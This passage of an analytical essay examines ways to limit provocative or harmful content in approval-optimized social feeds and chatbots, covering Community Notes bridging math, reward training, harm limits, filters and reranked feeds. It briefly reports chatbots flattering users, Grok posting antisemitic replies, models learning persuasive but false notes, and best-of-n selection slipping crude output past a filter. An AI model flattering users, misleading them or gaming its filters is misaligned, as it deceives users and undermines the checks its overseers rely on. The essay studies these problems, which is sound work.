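In the bell-curve example, the plain joke beats the edgy one if w is above about 0.41. That threshold rises to about 1.6 if three-quarters of the people who dislike a joke leave without pressing the button. The team could estimate that share by surveying a random sample of viewers.

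The developer chooses the weight w, which determines how much one person's pleasure counts against another's disgust. Organized groups can abuse the dislike button by disliking everything their opponents post. Some trolls also enjoy being disliked, so the developer may want to hide the dislike count from authors.

The team can also survey users, either right away or some weeks later, for a considered judgment such as whether they want more answers like the last one. A later survey gives people time to tire of flattery or regret a quarrel that the chatbot encouraged. But if only 2% of users reply, the team needs to ask 50 people to get one reply, and those who reply may differ from the rest. The team would also have to train a reward model on the replies to predict how everyone else would respond, and a later survey would mean waiting weeks to learn whether a change had worked.

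Asking people what they want on reflection can also narrow what they see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* warns that ranking tweets by stated preference may reinforce echo chambers, because users mostly rejected attacks on their own side. In a private chat, the user is the only judge. If a chatbot tells a man that his wife should be more submissive, asking him to rate that answer again a month later still leaves out his wife's view. The outside raters who help to measure drift could supply a view other than the user's, but whoever recruits them then has a large say in what counts as transgressive.

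### Counting agreement across divides

Bridging keeps the same votes but counts them differently. The best-known example is Community Notes, a feature of X in which volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's original name. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

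rating ≈ μ + user intercept + note intercept + user factor × note factor.

- μ reflects how readily people in general rate notes as helpful.
- The user intercept measures how generous this rater is compared with others.
- The note intercept measures how helpful people find the note, after allowing for their generosity and viewpoint.
- The two factors place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

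The system looks for the values that best fit all the past ratings, without being told which side anyone is on. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) points out that the user factor closely follows politics, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning ones.

X shows a note if its intercept, which measures approval that shared politics can't explain, is at least 0.40. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the fitting procedure penalizes large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors (0.15 against 0.03). If shared politics can explain a note's popularity, the model therefore attributes most of that popularity to the factors, and the intercept stays low.

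Suppose four people rate two jokes, one mocking right-wing voters and the other about parking. Three of the raters lean left (user factor −1) and one leans right (+1). All four are equally generous, so their user intercepts are zero, and μ is 0.3. They can also give a middling rating of 0.5, as Community Notes now allows.

| | Left 1 | Left 2 | Left 3 | Right | Likes (ratings of 1) | Intercept | Factor |
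|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about right-wing voters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Joke about parking | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.53 | +0.17 |

The political joke wins on likes, by three to two. Ignoring the penalties, the best-fitting values for each joke are

intercept = (left average + right average)/2 − μ

factor = (right average − left average)/2.

The political joke averages 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so its intercept is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20, below the threshold. The parking joke averages 0.67 on the left and 1 on the right, so its intercept is 0.53. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that a text that divides people gets a large factor and a small intercept. The calculation gives each camp equal weight, so the left can't win by having more voters.

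An earlier version of the system recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. If nine raters in ten lean left, a note that pleases only the left passes with 90%. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users and found that people of different political affiliations more often considered notes helpful when they were chosen by bridging than when they were chosen without it.

The main drawback is that much good material never appears. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty works like nine imaginary ratings that pull each note's intercept towards zero. The parking joke, with an intercept of 0.53 before the penalty, would need about 27 ratings, split evenly between the camps, to reach 0.40. The penalty stops a few friends from getting a note published, but it also holds back notes that most people would have welcomed. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report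 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X shows only about 10% of the human-written notes that have enough ratings to judge.

Bridging also needs people from different camps to rate the same text. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, so a developer would have to show answers to a panel. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) did this for answers on political issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, an answer that took one side's perspective got an average approval of about 0.75 from that side and less than 0.5 from the other. A simple average would favour whichever side had more people on the panel, so the study looked for answers that both sides approved of equally and as highly as possible.

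Some critics fear that bridging silences minorities. It protects a minority that forms one of the two camps, like the right-wing voter in the example. But *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X's system uses only one scale of viewpoints. People who stammer are found on both the left and the right, so a cruel joke about stammering could please both camps and pass easily, while a complaint by people who stammer might fail because neither camp cares about it. Raters decide which notes appear, but the system's designers decide how many kinds of disagreement count. The designers could add more scales or require approval from particular groups, but somebody would then have to choose the groups.

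### Training models on cross-group approval

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using bridging to train the models that write notes. A reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a draft, and the note intercept calculated from those predictions would be the reward. The paper calls this reinforcement learning from community feedback. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citations, which are closer to a measure of popularity than of bridging.

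Li and colleagues presented a plan, without results, and described two ways it could go wrong. A model could learn to write persuasive but false notes, since raters don't always check the facts. It could also settle on a bland style that they call "optimally inoffensive". Blandness does little harm to a correction about a misleading photograph, but it could ruin a joke. They suggested rewarding notes for novelty as well. Another option is to use bridging as a minimum standard, rejecting any joke whose intercept is too low and then choosing the funniest of the rest.

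By June 2026 X was using a model trained on this kind of feedback to help write Community Notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe an automated writer that uses two versions of Grok, one trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful. The writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, and human raters still decided which ones appeared. A year earlier Grok had posted antisemitic replies while following instructions to be engaging, so models from the same family can write very differently when the task and the measure of success change.

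The training may explain only part of the result. The automated writer also discards drafts that other models predict will fail, and deletes notes that early raters score poorly. Before an AI writer can publish, a classifier must label at least 98% of its sample notes free of harassment and abuse.

Li and Bakker tested a model that had instructions but no special training. Over three months it published 1,614 notes, which they compared with human notes on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the model's notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters also tagged the model's notes as more neutral in language and better sourced. X showed a smaller share of the model's notes (13%, against 18% of human notes), but the model's notes usually arrived later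 and so had fewer ratings. Requiring approval across political camps seems to favour neutral language, which a model can produce without training on votes.

The Habermas Machine is a clearer case of training on a group's approval. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Participants write their opinions on a social or political question, and the system drafts statements for the whole group, then revises them in response to the participants' criticisms. Tessler and colleagues trained it with supervised fine-tuning and a reward model to maximize the group's approval ratings.

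In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred statements written by the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, to those written by human mediators, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after using it, but not after only sharing opinions. Tessler and colleagues also report that it gave dissenting views a prominent place and didn't just appeal to the majority.

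Here, optimizing for approval led to common ground instead of provocation. That fits the earlier suggestion that approval favours hostility towards people who have no vote. Everyone in the group rated the statements, so an insult to any member would have lowered approval. But the task was to find agreement. A group with no immigrants could also still agree on a statement that was unfair to immigrants. Approval of a statement is also a narrow measure of a good discussion. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the *Communications of the ACM* blog, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that deliberation depends on.

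### Limits in the training objective

If a team keeps a divisive approval signal, it can stop the model from pursuing approval at any cost. Meta did this with its chatbot by adding a safety reward to the reward for hearts. The drawback of a weighted sum is that enough approval can outweigh any amount of harm. Suppose a team compares two versions of a chatbot by

score = approval rate − 2 × rate of harmful answers.

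| Version | Approval | Harmful answers | Weighted score | Meets a 2% limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 1% | 48 | Yes |
| Edgy | 60% | 5% | 50 | No |

The edgy version wins on the weighted score, so the team accepts four more harmful answers in every hundred in return for ten more approvals. If the team raises the weight from 2 to 3, the cautious version wins by 47 to 45, but an edgy version with 70% approval would beat it again. With a hard constraint, the team maximizes approval only among versions that give harmful answers at most 2% of the time, which rules out the edgy version however popular it is.

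One way to train a model under such a limit is to adjust the weight on harm after each round:

new weight = old weight + step × (harm rate − limit), with a minimum of zero.

If the limit on the harm rate is 2%, the measured rate is 5% and the step size is 20, the weight rises by 0.6. It keeps rising until the harm rate falls to the limit.

A chatbot that gives harmful advice only to a vulnerable 2% of its users, like the one in the earlier experiment, would meet a 2% limit, so the team should also set a limit for each kind of user. A limit may also encourage output that only just meets it. Zuckerberg wanted to solve this problem by demoting borderline posts, and a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the limit would have a similar effect.

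With either method, the company's policy staff decide what counts as harmful. A hard limit, such as two harmful answers in a hundred, is easier for outsiders to understand than a weight of 0.3, since few people could say what that weight permits. The team can also relabel votes for unsafe answers before training, which replaces the voters' judgment with the team's own.

A stronger KL penalty doesn't require anyone to define harm, but it limits good changes along with bad ones. In the opening section's example, raising β from 1 to 5 holds the share of crude jokes to 12% instead of 23%. But if clear explanations have the same one-point advantage and start at 50%, their share rises to only 55% instead of 73%. The penalty also preserves the starting model's behavior, so it can't help if that model was already crude.

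Stopping training early has similar drawbacks. It works well against reward hacking, because the team can stop when people's ratings start to fall. But if the crowd really enjoys insults, its ratings keep rising, so the team needs a separate measure of insults to decide when to stop.

### Filters

A filter checks each output and blocks those it classifies as too transgressive. The team can add or change a filter quickly because doing so doesn't require changing the model. But strong selection for approval can defeat a filter that seems accurate.

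Take the earlier case in which 10% of a model's jokes are crude and the reward model prefers every crude joke to every clean one. Suppose the filter catches 90% of crude jokes. If the model writes one joke at a time, only about 1% of the jokes that get through are crude. With best-of-16 sampling, the system delivers a crude joke whenever at least one of the sixteen gets past the filter:

1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.10)¹⁶ ≈ 15%.

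That share is higher than the model produced before any filtering or selection. With best-of-100, it is 63%. To get the share down to 1% with best-of-16, the filter would have to catch more than 99% of crude jokes. If crudeness were less strongly linked to predicted approval, selection would raise the share less. A team should still test a filter on the outputs that selection favours, because a random sample will make the filter look better than it is.

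The people who label a filter's training examples largely decide what it blocks, and the company decides how strict it is. Asking the model not to offend is easier, but it had little effect on toxicity in the experiment with jokes.

Filters and limits can also remove transgression worth keeping. A cartoon that mocks a president offends the president's supporters, and protests against a widely accepted injustice offend most people at first. Bridging would suppress both, since they would need approval from the people they offend.

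This objection is more persuasive for satire, which can work by offending people, than for advice to drive home drunk, which is just as dangerous when it is funny. A team could therefore prohibit encouragement of harm, allow satire for people who ask for it, and keep insults out of answers to everyone else. Users would then decide for themselves in most cases, but the people being mocked would still have no say.

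### Reranked feeds

Platforms can also move hostile posts further down a feed without removing them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X with a browser extension during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts down the feed if they expressed at least four of these attitudes. One of the researchers told Northeastern University's news service that the team kept the posts in the feed because of concerns about censorship.

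Over the seven days of reranking, people in this group saw 91% fewer such posts than a control group. Afterwards they felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. In surveys inside the feed, they also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale.

The 2024 version of the paper found no statistically significant change in engagement. ScienceBlog, covering the version published in *Science* in 2025, reports that people spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, but reacted slightly more often to the posts they saw. The eight attitudes also don't match the usual meaning of transgression. For example, one is opposition to working with the other party, which many voters would call a principle.

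Reducing the influence of extreme users may require fewer judgments about individual posts. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 American Bluesky users. An engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the 2024 election and by nearly 80% after it, compared with a newest-first feed. A third feed reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly. Its users saw less toxic content than those with the engagement-based feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more.

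William Brady, who led the study, told Kellogg Insight that the third feed involved no "top-down decision about content itself". But Northwestern says the feed's design also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If this relied partly on a classifier, the classifier's designers helped decide what was unacceptable.

The largest test had more mixed results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people either their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

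The results varied between the five alternatives. One ranked posts higher for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and lower for insults and moral outrage. It reduced hostility between the parties by 0.04 standard deviations, without a detectable loss in user experience. Another used bridging with simulated voters, replacing political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. It had no clear effect on hostility between the parties, and it reduced the time people spent on X. The failure could be due to the language model's predictions or to the idea itself, and the experiment doesn't show which.

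### What a company might lose

A company that gives up some engagement may lose users to one that doesn't. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching people from a newest-first feed to X's algorithmic feed increased their engagement, so a platform that abandoned its algorithm could expect to lose some of that engagement.

Smaller changes reduce engagement less. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative feeds reduced active use per person by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (a little over two hours a year) and 0.20 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. X's normal ranking evidently wasn't maximizing the time people spent there, so at least some changes might reduce hostility at no commercial cost.

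These figures cover only computers. The researchers couldn't alter the feeds on people's phones, so anyone who missed the old feed could still find it there. The experiments also didn't test what happens when a rival company advertises a more provocative service. But the results may understate the benefits of changing a whole platform, because people would then have less reason to write hostile posts.

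How many users a chatbot company would lose by adding restrictions depends on what it restricts. Voters on Chatbot Arena strongly disliked refusals, so a company that refuses risky requests more often may well lose the people who make them. Keeping unrequested insults out of ordinary answers should drive away far fewer users, since there is little sign that people want such insults. A law that applied the same limits to every company would remove the advantage of being the least strict. But legislators, who are among the most frequent targets of satire, would then decide what is unacceptable.
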